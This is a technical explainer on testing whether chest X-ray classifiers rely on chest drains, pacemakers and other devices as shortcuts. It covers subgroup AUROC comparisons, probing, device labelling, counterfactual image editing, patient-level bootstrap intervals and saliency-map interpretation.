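# Testing whether chest radiograph models rely on medical devices: saliency maps, masking, inpainting and counterfactual images

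## Why device reliance is suspected and why accuracy figures cannot settle it

A chest radiograph classifier is a computer model that scores a chest X-ray for each finding on a fixed list, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. Most are neural networks, trained on large collections of past hospital images that are labelled with the findings they show. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels, but does not specify which part of the image a score should come from. Hospital patients carry drains, catheters, wires and pacemakers (devices, for short), which often stand out on the image more sharply than the disease does. If a device appears mainly in patients with one disease, a network can fit its labels better by responding to the device. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A model relies on a device if its output changes when the device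 in the image changes and everything else stays fixed.

The most studied case is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or wholly collapses. On a radiograph, the edge of the lung appears as a thin line with only dark air beyond it. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain goes in after the diagnosis, and the patient then has more radiographs to check the tube and the lung. These later images also enter the datasets, and many are labelled "pneumothorax" and clearly show a drain.

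Clinics mostly want the software to detect pneumothorax before it has been treated. The models in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, for instance, are meant to move likely emergencies up the reading queue when review may be slow, such as overnight. A patient in that queue waiting for a first diagnosis will usually have no drain.

Pacemakers raise the same worry about heart disease. Cardiologists implant them for heartbeat disorders, which often occur with a weak or enlarged heart, so the metal box below the collarbone is a fair guide to the diagnosis even without looking at the heart. ECG wires are less specific, because nurses attach them to any patient whose heartbeat needs monitoring. These patients tend to be sicker, so the wires appear alongside many kinds of serious findings.

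### The gap between patients with and without drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a model detected pneumothorax in patients with and without a chest drain. The model was a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, which another researcher had trained on NIH ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed were very often the ones without a drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing) was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four fifths of the pneumothoraces in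 the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. Pneumothorax is usually benign once treated but can be fatal if it is not.

Anyone who has to judge such a gap should ask which negatives went into it. If both groups of positives face the same negatives, the overall AUROC is simply the average of the two group values, weighted by the share *s* of positives that have a drain:

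AUROC = *s* · AUROC(drain) + (1 − *s*) · AUROC(no drain)

With *s* = 0.8, the figures above give 0.91, not 0.87, so they cannot all have been calculated from the same positives and one common pool of negatives. The paper does not explain the difference. This hardly weakens the finding, but it makes the size of the gap hard to compare with later ones.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a cleaner result on this point. They trained networks on CheXpert, another large public dataset, and tested them on sets of 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. With the largest training set (24,000 images), the AUROC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax had a drain and 0.77 when none had. An even mixture gave 0.81, which matches the formula. On images from NIH ChestX-ray14, which was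 not used in training, the two values were 0.81 and 0.66. More training data raised all the scores but narrowed the gap only slightly, from about 0.10 with 4,000 training images to 0.08 with 24,000 on CheXpert.

Newer models that learn by matching images to text also show the pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, and five did better on pneumothoraces with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on the study's main dataset. But not every model has this gap. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) examined a commercial model whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Its AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did no worse, within a margin of 0.05, on patients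 without drains.

### What else could produce the gap

A subgroup comparison sets one group of patients against another, and patients with drains differ from patients without them in more than the drain.

Where researchers have measured pneumothorax size, it does not explain well why models do better on patients with chest drains. Size is a reasonable explanation to test because doctors are more willing to drain a large pneumothorax, and a large one is easier to see, so a model that looked only at the lung might still do better on the drained patients. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, used 1,476 radiographs of pneumothorax in patients lying on their backs. A tube was present in 72 per cent of the cases narrower than 1 cm, 76 per cent of those between 1 and 2 cm and 72 per cent of those wider than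 2 cm. Perhaps the drains had already shrunk the air pockets by the time of the image. Model scores barely distinguished even the widest pneumothoraces without a tube from healthy controls with one (AUROC 0.55).

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, also found no link between pneumothorax size and the presence of a tube in another dataset, where 77 per cent of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces had a tube, against 71 per cent of the largest. They then tested eight large pretrained networks, each with a simple classifier on top, on the smallest quarter alone. The better ones detected about 96 per cent of the small pneumothoraces that had a tube. Without a tube, all eight did no better than guessing. When the task was to outline the pneumothorax, the tube brought no such advantage, and the best model was slightly worse on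 the images with tubes. If the drained cases were just easier to see, one would expect the models to outline them better too.

So size is a weak explanation in those two datasets. It could still explain the original gaps, because neither Oakden-Rayner and colleagues nor Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues matched their groups for size.

Projection is harder to dismiss. The X-ray beam usually passes from back to front (PA) in patients who can stand, and from front to back (AP) in patients in bed, which magnifies the heart and changes the look of the whole image. The link between projection and disease is strong enough that *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses separate PA and AP classifiers for fluid around the lung. For drains, however, the direction of the effect is not obvious. A model may associate images taken in bed with illness, but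 pneumothoraces are also harder to see in these images, and Seah and colleagues saw their model's largest drop in performance in patients who were not upright.

Patients who need a drain often have other devices and other abnormal findings. In *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), annotators marked the devices on 1,000 children's radiographs and found a median of 19 device instances per image; nine images in ten had at least two kinds of device. The curators chose images that contained devices, from only 105 patients, so images from ordinary wards will show fewer, though a drain is still rarely the only device. In the test set of Seah and colleagues, 70 of the 166 studies with simple pneumothorax also showed air under the skin, a finding present in only 148 of all 2,557 studies. A network could respond to that air, or to a breathing tube, and produce the same gap without responding to the drain.

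The reason a model misses undrained pneumothoraces may not matter much to a hospital choosing triage software, because the model is a poor choice whatever the cause. The reason does matter to anyone who wants to repair the model or predict where it will fail next, because removing the influence of drains will not help if the model was responding to something else.

High accuracy on patients without drains does not rule out reliance on drains either. Seah and colleagues tested their model on such patients, excluding those with drains from both the positives and the negatives, so drains could not affect how the images were ranked. The good result shows that the model can detect a pneumothorax without a drain, but not that a drain leaves its score unchanged. A model that detects pneumothorax well from the lung itself may still raise its score when a drain is present, causing false alarms in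 patients whose lungs have re-expanded.

### Correlation, encoding and use

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims: that the device correlates with the label, that the model encodes the device, and that the model uses it.

The correlation between a device and a diagnosis is a property of the dataset and can be measured by counting images, without a model. In the dataset of Li and colleagues, 74 per cent of the pneumothorax images had a chest tube, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

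A network computes long lists of numbers, its internal representation, as it turns an image into a score. It encodes the drain if one can tell from those numbers whether a drain is present. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on those numbers while the network stays frozen.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes at successive depths of the image network in MedCLIP, one of the six models that Sourget and colleagues had tested. On NIH ChestX-ray14, the last probe reached an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They also measured each probe's confidence, defined as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence was similar across all groups for most of the network's depth but diverged near the end.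 There, among patients with no pneumothorax, it was higher for those with a drain label than for those without.

This is indirect evidence that the late layers contain information correlated with drains, because the probes were trained to predict pneumothorax rather than drains. A direct test would train them on the drain labels. The confidence measure also counts distance from 0.5 in either direction, so the curves alone do not show whether a drain pushed predictions for healthy patients towards a false positive. Nor is the small gap of 0.028 good evidence that MedCLIP is safer than the older networks. Pedersen and colleagues divide their negatives by drain label too, and if the subgroup AUROCs follow that division, they compare positives with drains to negatives with drains, so a drain gives the positives little advantage.

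Even a probe that detected drains perfectly would not show that the model uses them, because a probe has its own weights and can pick out information that the model's output ignores. The probes here also learned from NIH labels, in which drains and pneumothorax tend to occur together, so any reliance they show may have arisen in the probes and not in MedCLIP. Sourget and colleagues make the general point about age, sex and race. Simple classifiers could recover these attributes from their six models, but this does not establish that the models use them as shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on the same distinction. In its example, a model that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender internally, but what matters is whether its score would change if the gender did.

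*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the information a network encodes can differ from the information that determines its output. Kina and Petersen chose CheXpert training images so that three quarters of the pneumothoraces had a drain and three quarters of the other images had none. A DenseNet-121 reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that fitted this pattern and 0.23 on images that broke it. An AUROC of 0.23 means that the network usually ranked drained patients without the disease above undrained patients with it; difficulty with undrained pneumothoraces alone would not have pulled the score below 0.5. Yet when Kina and Petersen left the network unchanged and rescaled its scores separately for images with and without drains, the AUROC was 0.73 on both sets of test images. The network had therefore encoded information about the disease,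 but the drain had outweighed it in the output.

This is about as much as a comparison between groups of patients can show, and the drain labels still leave some doubt. Kina and Petersen got most of them from a neural network detector, whose AUROC was 0.84 on a test of 60 images, and kept only the images it labelled with the highest confidence. The scores therefore depended on whatever the detector responds to, which is probably the drain but may include other features that tend to appear with it.

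### Labels for devices, and their errors

Every test requires knowing which images contain the device. Neither NIH ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert comes with a label for drains, so somebody has to add one.

People can identify chest drains by eye. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers, neither with medical training, studied guides to tubes and then labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from NIH ChestX-ray14. They kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. A detector trained on these labels did about as well against a radiologist's labels (AUROC 0.90 to 0.93) as against their own, which suggests that the annotators' labels were reliable. But the images they excluded were presumably the ones with faint or half-hidden drains.

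Getting device labels from radiology reports takes less work. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* used report keywords to find several of its patient subgroups. Clinicians checked 150 studies for each set of keywords and found few false hits. The search may still have missed patients, and it could not identify those with wires in the breastbone. Device names can also be ambiguous. Under the labelling instructions in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), drains around the heart, feeding tubes and breathing tubes do not count as chest tubes.

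Researchers resort to automatic detectors to label very large datasets, and the errors become serious. The labels of Damgaard and colleagues cover only patients with pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on them and used it to label everyone else. In the resulting labels, which Pedersen and colleagues used, 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax (46 per cent) are marked as having a drain, against 11 and 13 per cent in the datasets of Li and of Rudolph. The patients differ, but many of those drains are probably false positives. The labels also miss drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found that three labelled "no drain" contained one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the labels cannot be trusted without checking. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a much better detector, with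 97.1 per cent accuracy and no missed drains on its test images, but those images came from the same pneumothorax-only collection, so the figure does not carry over to patients without the disease.

Random errors in the drain labels shrink the gap between subgroups by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose that 30 per cent of the pneumothoraces labelled "no drain" do have one, that the true values are 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, and that both groups are compared with the same negatives. The "no drain" group would then score 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.82, and the gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.12. Errors that depend on the disease are worse because they can create a gap or hide one. A drain detector trained only on images from pneumothorax patients is likely to make such errors.

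Presence labels are enough for comparing subgroups, but editing a device out of an image requires a mask marking its pixels. Masks take far more work to produce, as the 19 instances per image in *PCXR-Copilot* suggest. A mask that is too narrow leaves a rim of the tube in the image, while one that is too wide can cover the edge of the lung, where the pneumothorax shows.

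## Defining the effect before choosing a test

A tester can use a mask to erase the device from a radiograph and compare the model's scores before and after. The difference is easy to misread, because erasing a drain can leave the score unchanged even in a model that would report a pneumothorax in every healthy patient with a drain. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which images to edit and what the edit must not change.

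### The effect on one image and on a group

Let *f* be the model's logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability it gives for the disease. Take a radiograph *i* in two versions that differ only in the device, *x*ᵢ(1) with it and *x*ᵢ(0) without it. The device effect on that image is

δᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ(1)) − *f*(*x*ᵢ(0))

One version is the real radiograph and the other comes from editing. The subtraction is always "present minus absent", whichever version is real, so a positive value means that the device raises the score. For a stated group *G* of *n* images, the average device effect is

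Δ(*G*) = (1/*n*) · Σ δᵢ, summed over the images in *G*

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the same kind of average for any feature a person can recognise in an image. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the effect of colour was zero. An explanation method based on correlations still gave colour a score of 1.0.

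The effect also depends on how the images are made, which Goyal and colleagues include in their notation. A model may respond differently to the same straight tube pasted into every image than to added drains that bend and overlap the ribs as real ones do. Reports of a device effect should therefore include the editing method. The definition also assumes that one feature can change alone, so for a drain, the tester must decide whether the stitches and the air under the skin around the tube count as part of the device.

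### Four combinations of disease and device

A radiograph can show a pneumothorax with a drain, a pneumothorax alone, a drain alone (usually because the lung has re-expanded and the tube is still in) or neither. Each edit changes an image from one of these combinations to another.

| Edit | Starting image | Resulting image | What the change in score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the drain | Pneumothorax and drain | Pneumothorax only | Device effect in a diseased lung |
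| Erase the drain | Drain only | Neither | Device effect in a healthy lung |
| Insert a drain | Pneumothorax only | Pneumothorax and drain | Device effect in a diseased lung |
| Insert a drain | Neither | Drain only | Device effect in a healthy lung |
| Remove the disease | Pneumothorax and drain | Drain only | Effect of the disease while a drain is visible |

There are thus two device effects to measure, one in diseased lungs and one in healthy lungs, and a tester can measure either by erasing or inserting the device. The choice often depends on which images are available. Images of healthy lungs with a drain are often scarce, as in the dataset of Li and colleagues.

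### Erasing a drain does not undo the treatment

"The same patient without the drain" can mean two things. The pixel counterfactual is the same chest at the same moment, with the tube erased from the image. The treatment counterfactual is the patient as they would have been if no doctor had inserted a drain, in which case the lung would also look different.

Without a drain, a pneumothorax shrinks on average by 1.25 to 2.2 per cent of the volume of that side of the chest per day, according to *New insights into spontaneous pneumothorax*. At that rate, one that fills 30 per cent of that side would take roughly two to three and a half weeks to clear. A drain can re-expand the lung much sooner. If it has done so by the next day's radiograph, the pixel counterfactual shows an expanded lung without a tube, while the treatment counterfactual shows a lung that is still partly collapsed. A good model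 should give the collapsed lung the higher pneumothorax score.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates the total effect of a cause from its direct effect, which is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything else stays fixed. One of his examples is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect can hide its direct effect. A chest drain can also have opposing effects on a model's score, because the visible tube may raise it while the re-expanded lung lowers it. Reliance on the drain is a direct effect, so the pixel counterfactual is the right one for testing it, and the only one that image editing addresses.

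Some generative editors change more than the variable they are told to change. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways of instructing an editor. A deterministic edit changes the chosen variable and holds the others fixed. An undirected edit also changes whatever usually accompanies that variable. A causal edit changes the variable and only what it affects, following a graph that the researcher supplies. An undirected editor told to remove a drain would tend to remove some of the pneumothorax as well, because the two occur together in the training data. The pneumothorax score would then fall even if the model relied only on the lung, so a test of reliance on the drain needs a deterministic edit.

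A larger archive of radiographs would not supply the treatment counterfactual either. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that images and their labels alone cannot determine what an image would have looked like if some feature had been different. Evidence about untreated lungs has to come from untreated patients. *Comparison of Observation Alone Versus Interventional Procedures in Hemodynamically Stable Patients* describes a trial that randomly assigned 154 patients with moderate to large pneumothorax to a drain and 162 to observation. Even in this trial, 25 of the observed patients needed an intervention. Such a trial can show how the lungs of the two groups differ on average, but not what one drained patient's radiograph would have looked like without the drain.

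Pacemakers pose the same problem over a longer period. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *His-Purkinje system pacing reduced tricuspid regurgitation in patients with persistent atrial fibrillation*, followed eight patients and found that the ratio of heart width to chest width fell from 0.64 before implantation to 0.61 three months later. The study had no control group, so something other than the pacemaker may have caused the change. If the pacemaker did cause it, erasing the device from the later image leaves a smaller heart than the patient would have had without treatment. The operation can also injure the lung. *Navigating Complications in Cardiac Pacemakers* cites a Danish study of 28,860 patients in which 0.66 per cent developed a pneumothorax that needed a chest drain. Erasing only the pacemaker from such a patient's radiograph would leave the pneumothorax and the drain.

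### Two toy models

Even a perfect edit can produce a misleading result if the tester applies it to the wrong images, as two hypothetical models show. In both, "disease" and "drain" equal 1 when present and 0 when absent.

Additive model: logit = −3 + 4 · disease + 4 · drain

Either-cue model: logit = −3 + 6 · max(disease, drain)

| Image | Additive: logit | Additive: probability | Either-cue: logit | Either-cue: probability |
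|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 5 | 0.993 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Pneumothorax only | 1 | 0.731 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Drain only | 1 | 0.731 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 | −3 | 0.047 |

In the additive model, erasing the drain from a diseased image lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.731, a drop of 0.26. Adding a drain to a healthy image raises it from 0.047 to 0.731, a rise of 0.68. Both changes are exactly 4 logits. The probability changes differ because the probability scale is compressed near 1, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that the model relies on drains more in healthy patients. This is the main reason to measure the effect in logits.

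Measuring the effect in logits does not help with the either-cue model, which gives a high score when either pneumothorax or a drain is present. Erasing the drain from an image with pneumothorax does not change the score, because the disease alone is enough to produce it. Adding a drain to a healthy image raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.953. A tester who only erased drains from images of patients with pneumothorax would therefore measure a device effect of zero, even though the model raises a false alarm for every healthy patient with a drain.

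Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. They call this saturation and warn that methods that alter one input at a time can underestimate the importance of a saturated feature.

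Erasing a drain can fail to reveal the either-cue model's reliance on it when the disease is also in the image, because the disease alone keeps the probability high. In a healthy lung, erasing the drain lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.047, the reverse of the change produced by insertion. Insertion can also miss reliance. If the model needs both cues, with logit = −3 + 6 · min(disease, drain), adding a drain to a healthy lung changes nothing, while erasing one from a diseased lung lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.047. A null result in one row of the table of edits therefore excludes reliance only for that combination of disease status and edit.

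Some audit rules do not allow for this. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, counts a feature as causally exploited only if removing it produces a statistically significant drop in the probability of the suspect label. An either-cue model would go undetected if every text tested also contained a genuine cue for the label.

### Overdetermination in real classifiers

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when two or more causes are each sufficient for it. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) use the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. If either rock had been missing, the other would still have broken the window.

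Their method, CLEAR Image, tests image classifiers for this pattern. A generative network first produces a healthy-looking version of a diseased radiograph. The method divides both images into matching segments, swaps up to four healthy segments at a time into the diseased image, and records the classifier's probability after each swap. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts this probability from which segments remain diseased.

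In one CLEAR Image example, the classifier gave a radiograph with fluid around the lung a probability of 1. Swapping either of two segments for its healthy version left that probability unchanged, but swapping both lowered it to 0.43. In another example, the regression had an intercept of −4.9, so the fully healthy version had a probability of about 0.01. Restoring a single diseased segment added 11.7, which raised the logit to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Restoring a different segment alone also raised the probability above 0.99. CLEAR Image finds such sufficient causes by adding diseased segments to a healthy image. Adding one cue at a time would likewise reveal the either-cue model's reliance on each cue.

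By this criterion, 17 per cent of the radiographs were overdetermined. This figure comes from fitted equations. It does not estimate how often a drain and a lung edge are each sufficient, because White and colleagues edited only the lungs and excluded images that devices significantly obstructed. Redundant cues are also common outside medicine. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 everyday photographs for minimal parts that preserved at least 90 per cent of a network's confidence. About 30 per cent of the photographs had more than one such part, even though the parts could share at most one of the grid's 49 squares. Chest radiograph models probably use redundant cues too.

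### Choosing a summary

The signed mean difference, Δ(*G*), shows whether the device raises or lowers scores on average, but it can hide large effects that cancel out. If a drain adds 2 logits in half the images and subtracts 2 in the other half, the mean is zero. Effects can also cancel when results from erasing and inserting drains are pooled without matching their signs. If a drain raises the score, the original score minus the edited score is positive when the drain is erased and negative when it is inserted.

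The mean absolute difference averages the size of each change and ignores its direction, so opposite effects cannot cancel. However, it also counts random disturbance from the edit. If an edit only adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the signed mean is close to zero but the mean absolute difference is 0.4. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) report both measures in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. For one model trained on balanced data, the mean absolute difference was 0.12 in probability, although the signed means were within 0.02 of zero. Those figures could reflect editing noise or real effects in both directions. To distinguish them, the tester needs a sham edit, which applies the same procedure where it should not matter.

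The share of decisions flipped is the proportion of images whose score crosses the model's decision threshold after the edit. This measure is easy to explain to a hospital, but it depends heavily on the threshold. In the additive model, erasing the drain from a diseased image flips no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 and all of them at 0.8, although the device effect is 4 logits in both cases. Flips towards and away from the disease should be reported separately, since a single total mixes new false alarms with new misses. Weng and colleagues use the similar term "flip ratio" for the share of edited images that a classifier assigns to the intended class, which measures whether the edit worked rather than reliance on the device.

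Specificity on edited negatives is the share of disease-free images that the model classifies as negative after a device has been added to them. It is the measure closest to a harm that a clinic would notice, which is false alarms in patients whose lungs have re-expanded. On its own, it doesn't show how much the device changed the model's specificity, since a value of 0.70 could be a fall from 0.95 or no change. It also leaves out diseased patients, and if the model detects a pneumothorax in an image mislabelled as negative, that counts as a false alarm.

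The signed mean in logits is the best starting point for judging reliance, provided the tester reports it separately for diseased and healthy lungs and also shows the spread of individual effects. Reporting the groups separately requires disease labels, which a pooled comparison does not, but without them an either-cue model can look much safer than it is.

### Intervals that respect patients

Large radiograph collections contain several images per patient. CheXpert has 224,316 images from 65,240 people, about 3.4 each. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) points out that images from one patient share anatomy and disease. They are therefore not independent evidence. If each patient contributes three images and the device effects within a patient have a correlation of 0.6, the correct confidence interval is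 about 1.5 times as wide as one that treats the images as independent.

The remedy is to resample patients, a procedure called the patient-cluster bootstrap:

1. Compute δᵢ once for every pair of original and edited images.
2. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Keep all the pairs of each drawn patient, and count them again each time that patient appears.
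4. Calculate the average device effect for this draw.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95 per cent interval.

If *P* is the list of patients in one draw and patient *j* has *m*ⱼ images, step 4 is

Δ\* = (Σ over *j* in *P* of the sum of patient *j*'s δᵢ) / (Σ over *j* in *P* of *m*ⱼ)

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses this formula to compare two ways of editing radiographs on the same requests. One succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often than the other, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.8 from 5,000 resamples. Original and edited images also need to be resampled in pairs, because resampling them separately would lose the main advantage of comparing each patient with themselves.

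This formula gives every image equal weight, so a patient with twenty radiographs counts twenty times as much as a patient with one. Patients with long hospital stays, who often have drains, can dominate the result. Averaging within each patient first gives every patient equal weight. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) analyses medical scans both ways and notes that the two averages estimate different quantities. The tester should choose one before seeing the results.

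Software may also offer a "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the bootstrap percentiles around the original estimate. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of interval methods, found that it was almost always the least reliable.

A patient-level interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of patients. A generative editor may also fill the same gap differently on a second run, and a model retrained from another random start may rely on drains more or less. Repeating the edits and, where possible, the training shows how much these differences change the result. Even an interval that includes zero helps show how large the effect could be. An interval from −0.1 to 0.3 logits makes an average effect of 1 logit implausible in the group tested, but one from −2 to 2 does not.

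## Reading saliency maps that highlight tubes and pacemakers

Measuring a device's effect requires a second version of the radiograph, which someone has to create, whereas a saliency map requires only the original image and the model. The saliency map is a heat map laid over the radiograph that assigns each region a share in the model's output or an influence on it. If the map for "pneumothorax" highlights the chest drain, it seems to confirm at a glance the suspicion that the model relies on the drain.

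Researchers often judge these maps by eye. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified radiographs. They found complete or partial focus on the lungs or chest in 93 per cent, and noted attention to visible artefacts in 9 per cent. But a chest drain is also in the chest, so a model that relied on drains could score just as well for focus on the lungs or chest. How much a map can show also depends on how the software calculates it.

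### How the maps are made

A gradient map starts from the pixels. The software runs the image through the network to get the logit *f*, then works backwards to find how fast the logit would change if each pixel *x*ⱼ became slightly brighter:

*G*ⱼ = ∂*f* / ∂*x*ⱼ

The map usually shows the size of this derivative at every pixel. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists several variants. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, and another, Guided Backpropagation, also takes account of the sign of the signal passed back through the network. All of them start from a derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change. Erasing a drain changes hundreds of pixels by a large amount, so the derivative may predict its effect poorly.

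Class activation maps start from the other end of the network. A convolutional network such as DenseNet-121 reduces the radiograph to a coarse grid of *N* cells, and in each cell it stores a list of numbers, one per channel. It then averages each channel over the whole grid, a step called global average pooling, and adds up the averages with a weight for each. If *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) is the value of channel *k* in the cell at (*u*, *v*), *w*ₖ its weight for pneumothorax and *b* a constant, then

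*f* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*N*) Σ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*), with the second sum over all cells

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the channels within each cell first:

*M*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

*f* = *b* + (1/*N*) Σ *M*(*u*, *v*)

*M* is the class activation map. Its average over the grid, plus the constant, is the logit.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with a different final stage. It replaces the weights with averaged gradients and keeps only the positive part:

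αₖ = (1/*N*) Σ ∂*f* / ∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*))

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is *w*ₖ/*N* in every cell. Grad-CAM is then the class activation map divided by *N*, with the negative cells set to zero. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that the two calculations agreed to within rounding error on eight radiographs. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph, which makes the map look smoother and more detailed than it is.

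LIME and SHAP can both treat the model as a black box. They divide the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), hide different combinations of patches and record the model's score each time. Whatever fills the hidden patches can also change the score. LIME fits a linear equation that predicts the score from which patches were visible, and colours each patch by its coefficient. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 combinations per image for LIME. SHAP starts with every patch hidden, restores the patches one at a time and credits each with the change in score it causes, averaged over all possible orders. The full calculation is too slow for images, so researchers approximate it in different ways. Chapagai and colleagues estimated SHAP values from gradients and 50 background radiographs, while other studies use superpixels, so two "SHAP maps" may not be comparable.

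### Why a class activation map adds nothing to the score

Suppose the formula for *M* gives a grid of four cells the values 8, 2, 1 and 1, and *b* is −1. The logit is −1 + 12/4 = 2. Moving the 8 to a different corner changes the map but not the logit. The map is, as Chapagai and colleagues put it, a spatial rearrangement of the score, so it provides no independent evidence of whether the score is right. It can still show where in the grid the evidence for the score lies.

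The map alone doesn't give the device effect, because other features in the same cell can still raise its value after the device is erased. Suppose the 8 lies over a drain, so that cell contributes 8/4 = 2 logits. Suppose also that the edge of a collapsed lung runs through the cell and would give it a value of 5 without the drain. Erasing the drain then lowers the logit from 2 to 1.25, so the device effect is 0.75.

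Even this assumes that the drain affects only its own cell. Each cell in the last layer depends on an area of the radiograph much larger than the square it covers on the map, so erasing the tube may change cells far from it. A network that scored small patches separately and averaged the results would avoid this problem. Such a design need not reduce accuracy much. *MedicalPatchNet*, a patch-based network designed to be explainable, had an average AUROC of 0.907 on ten findings, against 0.908 for a conventional network. This approach is more useful for building a new model than for testing an existing one.

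### Measuring attribution on a device

Colour on a drain means little until one knows how much colour would fall there by chance. Chapagai and colleagues use a measure they call enrichment, which they apply to the chest as a whole. It works equally well with a device mask *D*. If *S*(*u*) is the non-negative value of the map at pixel *u*,

*E* = (sum of *S* inside *D* / sum of *S* over the whole image) / (area of *D* / area of the image)

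An *E* of 1 means that the device's share of the saliency equals its share of the image area. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, report the share of saliency inside the mask without dividing by the area. Their measure can compare models on the same images, but not a pacemaker with a thin wire, which covers less area.

Even enrichment needs a baseline, because maps usually concentrate on the chest whether or not it contains a device. In Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121, the median enrichment of the chest region was between 1.55 and 1.67 for the findings the model reported. A drain would tend to exceed 1 for this reason alone. The following procedure uses device-free images to allow for that:

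1. Choose the model output, the type of map and all its settings before looking at any maps.
2. Calculate *E* for each image with a device, using a mask of that device.
3. Copy each mask onto device-free radiographs with the same disease status and projection, aligned to the lungs, and calculate *E* there too.
4. Divide the average from step 2 by the average from step 3, separately for diseased and healthy lungs.
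5. Resample patients to get a confidence interval for this ratio.
6. Repeat with a slightly wider mask.

The last step accounts for maps that highlight an object's outline. Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the one a microscope leaves, to skin images and found that their models' maps mostly highlighted the circle's border. A map might also highlight a pacemaker's border, and part of the colour would then fall just outside a tight mask.

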